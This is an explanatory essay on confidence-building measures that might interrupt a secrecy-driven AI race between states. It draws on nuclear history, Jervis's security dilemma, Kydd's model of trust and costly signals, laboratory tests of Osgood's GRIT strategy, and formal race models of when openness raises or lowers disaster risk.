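# Confidence-building measures that could interrupt an AI secrecy spiral

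## What a secrecy spiral is and what confidence-building measures do

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps that rival states take to reduce the risk of misreading each other. A government may announce a military exercise before it begins, invite foreign officers to watch it, or keep a telephone line open to the rival's capital. Such steps usually don't limit the weapons either side can own. The United States and the Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War, and researchers have since proposed similar steps for artificial intelligence (AI).

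Such steps might reduce the danger of a secrecy spiral, a cycle in which one side hides its work, its rival assumes the worst, hides more and races faster, and the first side responds the same way. In AI, the cycle would begin when a government, or a company close to one, stops publishing what its newest models can do. It may have sound defensive reasons, such as preventing the theft of its methods. Without that information, officials in the rival government plan for the most capable system that could be hidden, because underestimating an opponent seems more dangerous to them than overestimating it. They buy more computing power, shorten safety testing and classify their own work. The first government sees its rival spending heavily and publishing less, takes this as confirmation of its fears, and tightens its secrecy again, so the cycle can continue even if neither side wants a confrontation.

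In ordinary arms races, each side responds largely to things it can see, such as ships and missile silos. In an AI race, there is much less to see. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that analysts cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments looking at the same evidence may therefore disagree about who is ahead.

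### The missing fission papers

Physicists went through part of such a cycle between 1939 and 1942. In early 1939, teams in New York and Paris found that a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and that these might split more atoms in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York who feared a German bomb, tried to persuade laboratories outside the dictatorships to circulate such results privately instead of publishing them. Leading British physicists promised their support, and Szilard's colleagues at Columbia University delayed their papers. The plan collapsed in April, when Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, but his team also doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact, and expected to lose credit and research money to anyone who broke it.

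Physicists adopted secrecy a year later by another route. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked the editors of scientific journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee, in which the government took no part, controlled all American publication on fission. By then Columbia had already withheld a crucial measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. German physicists measured the same quantity, got it wrong and abandoned carbon. Weart thinks publishing the Columbia result might conceivably have changed the course of the war, so concealing it had real defensive value.

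The secrecy also left a noticeable gap in published research. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov), a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, saw that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he first wrote to his former chief, Igor Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. When he got no answer, he wrote to Stalin, warning that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of neglecting the work.

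Flyorov's letter is good evidence that silence can give a secret away. It is much weaker evidence that silence speeds up a rival, because the museum's account leaves open whether Stalin ever saw the letter. A 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in the New York Review of Books gave more weight to espionage. It reported that Soviet agents had obtained information about a German project and the Maud Report, in which a British scientific committee judged an atomic bomb feasible. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* also traces the Kremlin's interest to intelligence about British and American work. Kurchatov took charge of a Soviet project in October 1942, but it remained small until Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima.

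Continued publication would not have kept Moscow calm either. In February 1941, before Flyorov noticed anything, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged military use of atomic energy and cited research papers, mostly foreign. The French results of April 1939 had already led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Secrecy did, however, add suspicion of any information that got through. Lavrenty Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, feared that the stolen reports from England were disinformation, although they were genuine.

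### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard explanation of why states that want only safety end up in such contests. His 1978 paper, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defines the dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Britain, for example, needed a navy to protect its shipping lanes, but the same navy could raid any other country's coast, whereas a householder who puts bars on the windows threatens nobody.

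Jervis compares the problem to Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, but if one runs after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but each hunter will stay only if he expects the others to stay too. Joliot's team in Paris reasoned in much the same way about the publication pact.

A government's choice between openness and concealment can depend heavily on how much it fears being exploited. Suppose two governments each score mutual openness at 4, hiding while the other is open at 3, mutual concealment at 2, and being open while the other hides at 1. If p is the probability that the rival will be open, openness is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) and concealment is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so openness is better when p is above 0.5. Now suppose that being open while the rival hides would be a disaster, scored at −7 instead of 1. The required probability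 rises to 0.9, even though neither government has become more hostile. Jervis accordingly treats the fear of exploitation as the strongest force behind the dilemma.

Reassurance can change both numbers. Inspection gives a government better grounds for a high estimate of p, and Jervis adds that breaking one large exchange into many small ones limits what either side can lose if the other cheats. The prisoner's dilemma is a harder version of the game, in which each side most prefers to hide while the other is open. In that version, no estimate of p makes openness the better choice in a single round, and cooperation depends on the two sides expecting to deal with each other repeatedly.

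Governments often make the dilemma worse by failing to see themselves as others see them. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. An official who believes this will take a rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions. Officials can easily make the same mistake about secrecy. They know why they classified their own programme and may assume the other side knows too.

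*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) presents the security dilemma as the rational basis of what Jervis called the spiral model, in which states that seek only security drive one another into competition. Reassurance can calm this kind of spiral. The rival deterrence model assumes that the other side wants to gain at one's own expense, in which case concessions help it. Jervis's example is British policy towards Hitler, which would have suited a Germany with limited grievances but instead "helped destroy Europe". France may have made the opposite mistake in the 1920s, when its heavy armament risked provoking hostility that it could have avoided.

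Analysts dispute which diagnosis fits the United States and China today. In *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals*, Ashford (2021) objected that American thinking focused too much on "revisionist" states, which want to overturn the existing order, and that Washington had neglected CBMs in favour of a military build-up. On AI, Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If they are right, American haste could create the race it is meant to win. But intentions can change, and Jervis concedes that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee what a state will want later. The sensible first steps are therefore ones that would do little harm if the optimistic diagnosis turned out to be wrong. Some actions may also help to tell the two kinds of rival apart, because a hostile state would lose too much by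 imitating them. Political scientists call these costly signals.

### What counts as a confidence-building measure

Definitions of CBMs differ mainly in scope. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) describes them as a class of arrangements for sharing information and increasing transparency. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security think tank, counts any action by one or more states that builds trust and helps prevent an unintended war. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) also includes measures that private organisations take. The wider definition is more useful for AI because companies build most of the leading models.

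Arms control differs from CBMs in that the parties agree to give up a weapon, a feature of a weapon or a way of using it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make the same distinction in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, separating transparency and cooperation from agreed limits and reductions. Verification means checking whether a party has kept a commitment. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable instrument for AI. This is a large part of the case for starting with CBMs, because a government can make a declaration or open a telephone line before anyone has worked out how to verify a limit.

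The boundaries are not sharp. The Canadian scholar Marie-France Desjardins, whose scheme CNAS adopts, counts inspections and limits on military readiness and operations as CBMs. Sorting the measures by what they do shows where each is likely to fail.

| Function | Military precedent | Possible use in AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | Exchanges of data on armed forces in Europe | Statements of computing power or of model capabilities | The declaration may be false or incomplete |
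| Notify | Advance notice of exercises | Notice before a large training run, the computation that builds a model from data | The sender decides what is large enough to report |
| Observe | Foreign observers at exercises; Open Skies flights | Joint testing of a model | The host can choose what visitors see |
| Communicate | The US–Soviet hotline of 1963 | A line for reporting serious AI accidents | The other side may not answer |
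| Restrain | Rules against dangerous manoeuvres at sea (1972) | A pledge to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands | A state can drop its restraint in secret |

None of these functions requires the states involved to be friendly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and their navies kept shadowing each other after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for their behaviour. In 1975 the Helsinki conference on European security made CBMs a formal part of diplomacy. Their later record outside Europe is mixed. CNAS notes that border agreements between India and China did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but probably kept the death toll down because both sides generally observed their rule against using firearms.

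### Two early catalogues for AI

The 2021 CNAS catalogue by Horowitz and Scharre covered military AI. Its broadest proposals were public principles, a code of conduct, talks between militaries, and Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings of experts from rival countries. To address accidents, Horowitz and Scharre proposed openness about how armed forces test their AI, common testing standards, shared civilian research on safety, visible markings on autonomous vehicles, areas closed to such vehicles, and an "autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 naval accord. The last two proposals were to keep every nuclear launch decision under human control and to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed submarines and aircraft. They offered all of these as material for discussion, and acknowledged that teaching a rival to test its systems properly may also give it better weapons. They considered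 talk of an AI arms race overblown, a view that was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now.

Shoker and colleagues shifted attention to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Their list came out of a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. It contained:

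- crisis hotlines;
- incident sharing;
- model, transparency and system cards, which describe a model's uses, limits and test results;
- content provenance and watermarks, which help people to recognise AI-generated material;
- collaborative red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous behaviour;
- table-top exercises that rehearse a crisis;
- sharing of datasets and evaluations.

Several of these measures already existed as consumer protection or company practice, which made them easier to start but did not make them convincing to a foreign ministry. The participants saw this problem with system cards in particular, because outsiders rarely have access to the underlying model and so struggle to check the results. A hostile state may also have reasons to exaggerate or understate them. The participants did not settle what would persuade a state to take part. Neither catalogue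 included declarations of computing power or advance notice of training runs, the two measures most directly relevant to a race to build stronger models.

Circumstances have changed since 2023. The leading developers now hold models stronger than any they have released, so a rival who reads the system card for a released product must still guess about the one in the laboratory. Governments have also become directly involved. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have formed partnerships with prominent AI companies to put frontier models to military use.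 A foreign government therefore has more reason than in 2023 to treat an American company's silence as a decision of the state.

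## Why a rival might believe a disclosure

A disclosure gives a rival reason to feel safer only if a state seeking dominance would be less likely to make it than a state that was not. Suppose Washington published the computing power behind its largest AI models and declared that none of them was a weapon. Officials in Beijing would know that a United States bent on dominance would also want them to relax and might publish the same figures, so the disclosure alone would not reassure them.

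The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of trust on this kind of reasoning. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. He extended the theory in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

### Trust as a probability

In Kydd's model, a state is either a security-seeker, which prefers to return a rival's cooperation, or a dominance-seeker, which prefers to exploit it. Each state knows its own type but has to guess its rival's. Kydd defines trust as the probability a state assigns to its rival being a security-seeker, so a state can trust a rival it dislikes.

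A numerical example shows how a disclosure can change a decision. A government is choosing between holding back a dangerous AI project and racing to finish it. Restraint is worth 4 if the rival is a security-seeker and 0 if it is a dominance-seeker, which will use the time to get ahead. Racing is worth 3 against a security-seeker and 2 against a dominance-seeker. If the government's trust, t, is the probability it assigns to the rival being a security-seeker, the expected value of restraint is 4t and that of racing is 3t + 2(1 − t), or t + 2, so restraint is better only when t is above 2/3. The government starts with a trust of 0.6, so it races, even though it thinks the rival is probably a security-seeker.

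Now the rival discloses details of its own programme. The government estimates that a security-seeker would do this with probability 0.8 and a dominance-seeker with probability 0.3. The chance that the rival is a security-seeker and discloses is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the chance that it is a dominance-seeker and discloses is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the total probability of disclosure is 0.60. Trust rises to 0.48/0.60 = 0.80 by Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability when evidence arrives. This is above the 2/3 threshold, so the government switches to restraint.

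| Situation | Trust | Value of restraint | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any signal | 0.60 | 2.4 | 2.6 | Race |
| After a disclosure | 0.80 | 3.2 | 2.8 | Restraint |
| After silence | 0.30 | 1.2 | 2.3 | Race |

Silence also lowers trust. In the example, a security-seeker has a one-in-five chance of keeping quiet for an innocent reason, such as protecting trade secrets. Dominance-seekers keep quiet far more often, so a government that hoped for a disclosure and got none cuts its trust in half.

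A rival's prior trust matters as much as the disclosure itself. A government whose trust started at 0.3 would reach only 0.53 after the same disclosure and would keep racing. With these figures, the disclosure changes the decision only if trust was already above about 0.43. Two ministries could therefore both reason correctly from the same document and reach opposite conclusions. A second disclosure of the same kind would raise the more suspicious ministry's trust to 0.75, but only if a dominance-seeker decided separately each time whether to disclose. A state that had already settled on deception would make the second disclosure as readily as the first.

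### Statements that cost nothing

Suppose the rival had merely declared that its intentions were peaceful. Security-seekers and dominance-seekers might both say so 90 per cent of the time. Trust would then be 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60, the same as before. Any other shared frequency would give the same result, because it cancels out of the fraction. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because a liar can make them as easily as an honest speaker.

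*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, considers private diplomatic assurances and finds some value in them. Officials who press the same goals over many meetings provide some evidence of what their government wants, and regular contact helps that government learn whether the other side believes its assurances. In some models, costless messages even make an arms race much less likely, provided that very few governments would arm regardless of what the other side did. That condition is hard to rely on when a government doesn't know how hostile its rival is.

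Costly signals are harder to imitate. Yoder and Haynes (2020) give several examples in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*: a state can cut its military investment, pass up easy chances to expand, or put its money into mainly defensive weapons. Each of these does more harm to a state that plans to attack than to one that does not.

A list of data centres costs little to publish, so its value as a signal depends on what happens to a government that publishes a false one. In the example, a dominance-seeker might publish a false list with probability 0.7 if nobody could check it. The rival's trust would then rise only to 0.63, and it would keep racing. If fear of inspection reduced that probability to 0.3, the same list would raise trust to 0.80, even if the inspectors never found anything.

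A rival may also see a company's disclosure as a signal from the company's government. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts who treated the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. Analysts with this view might wonder whether Washington had approved a company's disclosure to reassure them.

### Osgood's plan for small steps

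Somebody has to send the first costly signal, and a distrustful government would prefer that the other side did. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed a way round this in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction, or GRIT, and described it as an arms race in reverse. One side begins alone and follows a set of rules:

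- It announces each step beforehand and explains it as part of a general policy of reducing tension.
- It carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
- It invites a reply but does not demand one.
- It keeps the means to defend itself.
- It takes larger and riskier steps if the rival answers, and holds back if the rival does not.

Osgood also wanted the steps to vary, so that they would not all weaken the same part of a country's defences. President Kennedy's 1963 initiative is the best-known attempt at something similar.

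These rules fit Kydd's account of trust well, although Osgood wrote nearly four decades earlier. An announced date lets the rival check whether the first side kept its promise. Keeping the means of defence limits the damage if the rival is a dominance-seeker, so the first side needs less trust before it can act. In the worked example, if restraint had a payoff of 1 instead of 0 against a dominance-seeker, the minimum trust would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. A government with a trust level of 0.6 could then hold back without waiting for any disclosure.

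GRIT differs from tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other side's last move. Two tit-for-tat players can cooperate indefinitely, but if they start by harming each other, they keep doing so. A GRIT player tries to break this pattern by making a friendly move that the rival has not earned.

### Laboratory tests of GRIT

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested Osgood's ideas in experiments where subjects played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a simulated opponent. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds each against one of four strategies. The opponent using GRIT, Osgood's strategy, stated its general intention, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent when a subject exploited it. Of the other three opponents, one used announcements to deceive, one played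 tit-for-tat without communicating, and one cooperated half the time.

GRIT drew more cooperation than the other strategies, from both groups and individuals. The result for groups matters for diplomacy because committees and cabinets make many of the decisions, and earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals. GRIT's advantage disappeared towards the end of the last ten rounds, in which all four opponents cooperated every time without announcing it. A long enough run of cooperative moves may eventually draw as much cooperation as explaining them does.

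Unlike players who choose simultaneously, a government that takes the first step gives its rival a chance to exploit it. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, varied the order of play among 96 subjects, half of them women. The simulated opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds. In the next ten, it either continued as before or announced and carried out a conciliatory policy with some retaliation. In the last ten, it always cooperated. Subjects facing the conciliatory opponent cooperated more, even when they chose second and could have taken advantage of it. The difference lasted through the final ten rounds, unlike in the 1978 experiment, so the evidence on how long GRIT's advantage lasts is mixed.

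A secrecy spiral would already have created hostility before anyone tried GRIT. *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates* (Lindskold, Betz and Walters, 1986) tested conciliation after hostility in two studies with a total of 200 subjects. The opponent first ignored the subjects' moves, refused all cooperation, made threats or delivered insults, and then began a programme of carefully explained conciliation. Cooperation rose whatever form the earlier hostility had taken. In the second study, the opponent then went back to competing without explanation, and the subjects became highly competitive again, so the period of good relations had built little lasting trust.

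Some firmness seems to help. *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976) reports an earlier experiment in which 60 women could impose a ten-point penalty on an opponent, who could retaliate with 0, 5, 10 or 20 points. The opponent then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. During the first block of promises, subjects who had faced equal retaliation of 10 points cooperated more than those who had faced 5 or 20. This supports Osgood's advice to keep the means of defence, and suggests that an excessive response can undermine a later offer of peace.

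Most of these games had no political setting, but Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, described the game to 80 subjects as an arms race and gave them six levels of choice instead of two. GRIT again drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and it did best when the opponent also communicated. This is a reason for an AI developer or government to explain publicly why it is holding back, since a rival that notices an unexplained pause might attribute it to technical problems.

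It is harder to tell how far such results apply to governments. *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (Patchen, 1987) compared laboratory work with studies of relations between states. Both supported a general policy of reciprocity, with unilateral cooperative moves to break out of mutual hostility. This agreement supports the basic idea of GRIT more than it supports each of Osgood's rules.

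Laboratory subjects also find out after each round what the other player did, whereas a foreign ministry may never learn whether an AI disclosure was complete. The experimenters chose payoffs that let both sides gain from cooperation, but a real government may not want any agreement. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 1990) examines the Soviet–American talks of the mid-1950s, which had come close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty by May 1955. Declassified American documents indicate that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, so Soviet concessions could not have produced one, however well designed they were.

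### When a hostile state fakes the first step

In the 1978 experiment, subjects could catch the deceitful opponent quickly because they saw each of its moves. A patient state would be harder to catch, because it could earn trust by keeping every small promise for years and then break a large one when the gain was big enough. Offensive realists, who think that states must assume the worst about each other, argue that reassurance can't escape this problem. In their view, any step dangerous enough to put off a hostile state would also put off a frightened but peaceful one, so a hostile state could copy any step that a peaceful state would take.

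Kydd's reply is that a step of the right size exists between these extremes. His game has two rounds. In each of them both states choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and after the first they see what the other did. Yoder and Haynes set out simple payoffs for the second round:

| Outcome for a state | Security-seeker gets | Dominance-seeker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
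| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by s, the size of the first step. A dominance-seeker that fakes cooperation in the first round gives up s whatever its rival does. Against a cooperative rival it gets s instead of 2s, and against a rival that defects it gets −s instead of 0. But with probability t the rival is a security-seeker, which it can exploit in the second round for a gain of 2. Faking is therefore worthwhile only if s is less than 2t.

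A security-seeker gives up less than a dominance-seeker by taking the first step. Both risk the same loss if the other side defects, but the dominance-seeker also forgoes the profit from exploiting a cooperative rival. A security-seeker gains s by cooperating with another security-seeker and loses s by cooperating with a dominance-seeker, so when t is below 1/2, its expected loss from the first step is s(1 − 2t). It also has a chance t of earning 2 in the second round through honest cooperation, so it will take the first step if s(1 − 2t) is smaller than 2t.

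If trust is 1/3, a first step between 2/3 and 2 deters the dominance-seeker but not the security-seeker, so taking it reveals a state's type completely. If trust is only 0.1, the range runs from 0.20 to 0.25. The range never disappears, so Kydd holds that security-seekers can always find a way to reassure each other, however mistrustful they are at first. But when trust is 0.1, officials would have to choose a step within a range only 0.05 wide, and nobody can measure the value of an AI disclosure that precisely.

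When the step is too small, some hostile states may still not fake it. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) describes an equilibrium in which hostile states imitate the signal just often enough to keep the receiver undecided. In the worked example, that would happen if dominance-seekers disclosed with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3. Trust after a disclosure would then be 0.48/0.72, or exactly 2/3. Costly signals in that model still make conflict less likely to begin between two states without hostile aims, so signalling can be useful even when some states fake it.

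Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe in the late 1980s gave up what an expansionist Soviet leader would have wanted to keep. Even very suspicious American observers eventually changed their minds. The case shows how large a step may have to be to reassure a rival after decades of hostility, and publishing a safety document is a far smaller sacrifice than those withdrawals.

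### Testing Kydd's claim on people

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's game with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, at Purdue University. The subjects played for money in random pairs. The computer assigned each player a type, benign (a security-seeker) or hostile, and showed each player the chance that the other was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. Between rounds, each subject guessed the other's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

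The effects were in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth 0.2 of the second, benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals, so cooperation was only weak evidence that a player was benign. When the first round was worth twice as much, their share rose to nearly 85 per cent, but many benign players were too afraid to cooperate. Pairs of benign players did best when the first round's value was between these two levels.

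However, benign pairs cooperated much less often than the theory predicts. Kydd's model implies that two benign players should always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the experiment's 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate at any level of stakes was just over 40 per cent. Even with high initial trust, it peaked at 54 per cent. When initial trust was low, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate at intermediate stakes, although Kydd had argued that low trust need not prevent reassurance.

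Part of the trouble was excessive pessimism. In conditions where a rational benign player would have cooperated at the start, players defected 43.4 per cent of the time. When trust was high and the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second, a player could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating at first and 65 cents by defecting. The defectors also raised their trust less after seeing the other player cooperate, and guessed the other's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people rather than something the international system forces on everyone. If they are right, the effect of a disclosure may depend on which officials read it.

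Experienced policymakers might do better than undergraduates. A 2006 comparison by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz found that students and military officers made significantly different choices, but it used realistic policy scenarios, whereas the Purdue game was abstract. Yoder and Haynes are more confident in the direction of their results than in the exact rates when applying them to officials. Their caution seems right. The experiment is good evidence that very small and very large first steps both work badly, but weaker evidence for any particular success rate between Washington and Beijing.

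### When the later prize is enormous

Kydd compares the first step with what is at stake in the second round. Some people expect the second round in AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to prevail over every other country and stay ahead indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI could deliver this, but a government that believes it could might still fear for its survival. If the second round is worth that much, almost any disclosure a state could make today is tiny by comparison, and a state seeking dominance would gladly make it.

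A cost that would restrain the United States now might be trivial to it once AI had made it vastly richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They add a type shift problem. The states in Kydd's model keep the same aims, whereas real governments change leaders, and leaders may change their minds as dominance comes within reach. Even an honest signal in 2026 might therefore be weak evidence of what the government of 2032 would want. To see which signals could remain credible despite these problems, they use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, who sorts costs by when a state incurs them and whether they depend on its later conduct.

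| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Difficulty if the prize is enormous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that audiences at home and abroad could punish it for breaking | A dominant state may have little to fear from them |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Resources spent at the start | A hostile state will pay and wait |
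| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign military base | A hostile state will keep paying until it is ready to act |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Assets held in escrow | The deposit may be too small |

Sunk costs are an especially weak way to make a disclosure believable. Peaceful and hostile states would both like to prevent a rival from attacking before their AI is ready, but the hostile state has more to gain from the delay and so may be willing to spend more on reassurance. Heavy spending would then prove very little. An escrow arrangement is more promising because the state loses its deposit only if it breaks its promise, although governments have hardly any experience of using escrow for this purpose.

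These conclusions are bleakest for a rival that is certain both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. Few governments can be certain of either. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, or expect to catch up soon. A modest signal might then be enough to keep it from an extreme response such as a preventive attack, even if it still distrusted American motives.

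The rival's own view of the danger also matters. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states fear losing control of the technology less than they fear the other's victory, they race, and better signals of goodwill do not help. If they fear losing control more, they can reach a situation in which both would prefer to pause but each hesitates because the other might not. Trust and signalling then decide the outcome. A government in that position would benefit from evidence that its rival's leaders fear uncontrolled AI, since people who expect to be among the victims of a race have less reason to fake an interest in stopping it.

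## When openness makes a race worse

A rival can believe a disclosure and still react in a way that makes both countries less safe. Suppose Washington proves to Beijing that its best unreleased AI model is two months ahead of China's. Chinese officials no longer have to guess the size of the gap, but they also learn that a little less safety testing might put them in front. If the proof showed a two-year lead, they might instead look for a way to steal the model or sabotage the project.

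Disclosure can also give competitors useful knowledge. An account of how engineers trained a model spares them many failed experiments, and even knowing that a technique works helps them decide where to look. Physical details can also help an attacker choose targets. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a nuclear power might attack data centres and chip factories if it expected a rival's superintelligence to undermine its own deterrent.

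*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a game in which players represent governments and AI companies. Stealing algorithms and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) was among the most common moves, and the losing bloc often took military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war, so the games are better evidence of what tempts governments than of what they would do.

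### A race in which knowledge raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how knowledge about rivals affects safety. Each team has a capability, x, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, x − s, wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

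A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth almost s − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard will therefore choose the lower safety level whenever s is greater than Δ/e, and the leader has to reduce its safety to Δ/e to stay ahead. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.4 produces a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 per cent chance of disaster. A lead of 1 or more lets the leader be completely safe.

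If each team knows only its own capability, it can't tell whether the race is close. Weak teams gamble and strong teams are careful, so a disaster is likely only when the winner is weak, which means that both teams must be weak. The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Each team knows only its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
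|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 56% | 42% |

Openness raises the risk in the first three rows and lowers it in the last, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners can easily decide the race. The risk would be zero in all four rows if the teams did not even know their own capabilities, but a government usually has some idea of what its laboratories can do.

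The result depends on several assumptions. The team with the higher score always wins, so a tiny reduction in safety can decide a close race. Only the winner can cause a disaster. Each team chooses once and cannot make an agreement with its rival. The teams also reason correctly about what they can't see, so the model leaves out the worst-case guessing that drives a secrecy spiral.

The model also treats enmity as fixed, whereas confidence-building measures could reduce it. If µ is 2 and a disclosure cuts enmity from 1 to 0.5, the risk falls from 33 per cent under secrecy to 23 per cent under openness. A signal of the kind Kydd describes could therefore be worth sending even in a race where the information alone would increase the risk. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and note that secrecy can hinder it.

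### When information lowers the risk

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the higher score always wins. Performance in their model is again capability minus safety. A state whose performance is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20.

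Information now has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap in capabilities compete less, while states that discover a narrow one cut corners on safety. The first effect is stronger when decisiveness is low, because sacrificing safety then adds little to the chance of winning. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high, enmity is strong, and the range of possible capabilities is wide enough.

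In their main example, with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, the two risks are equal when m is 6, with openness safer below that value and secrecy safer above it. Other values of enmity and µ would change where the risks are equal, and the penalty for openness can be small. For the same enmity and µ, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give about 49 per cent for both risks when the higher score always wins.

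The race in the model becomes more dangerous if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. Each state then gains less from its own caution, because a careless rival can still cause one. This version probably fits AI better, since developers on both sides train and release powerful AI systems whether or not they are ahead.

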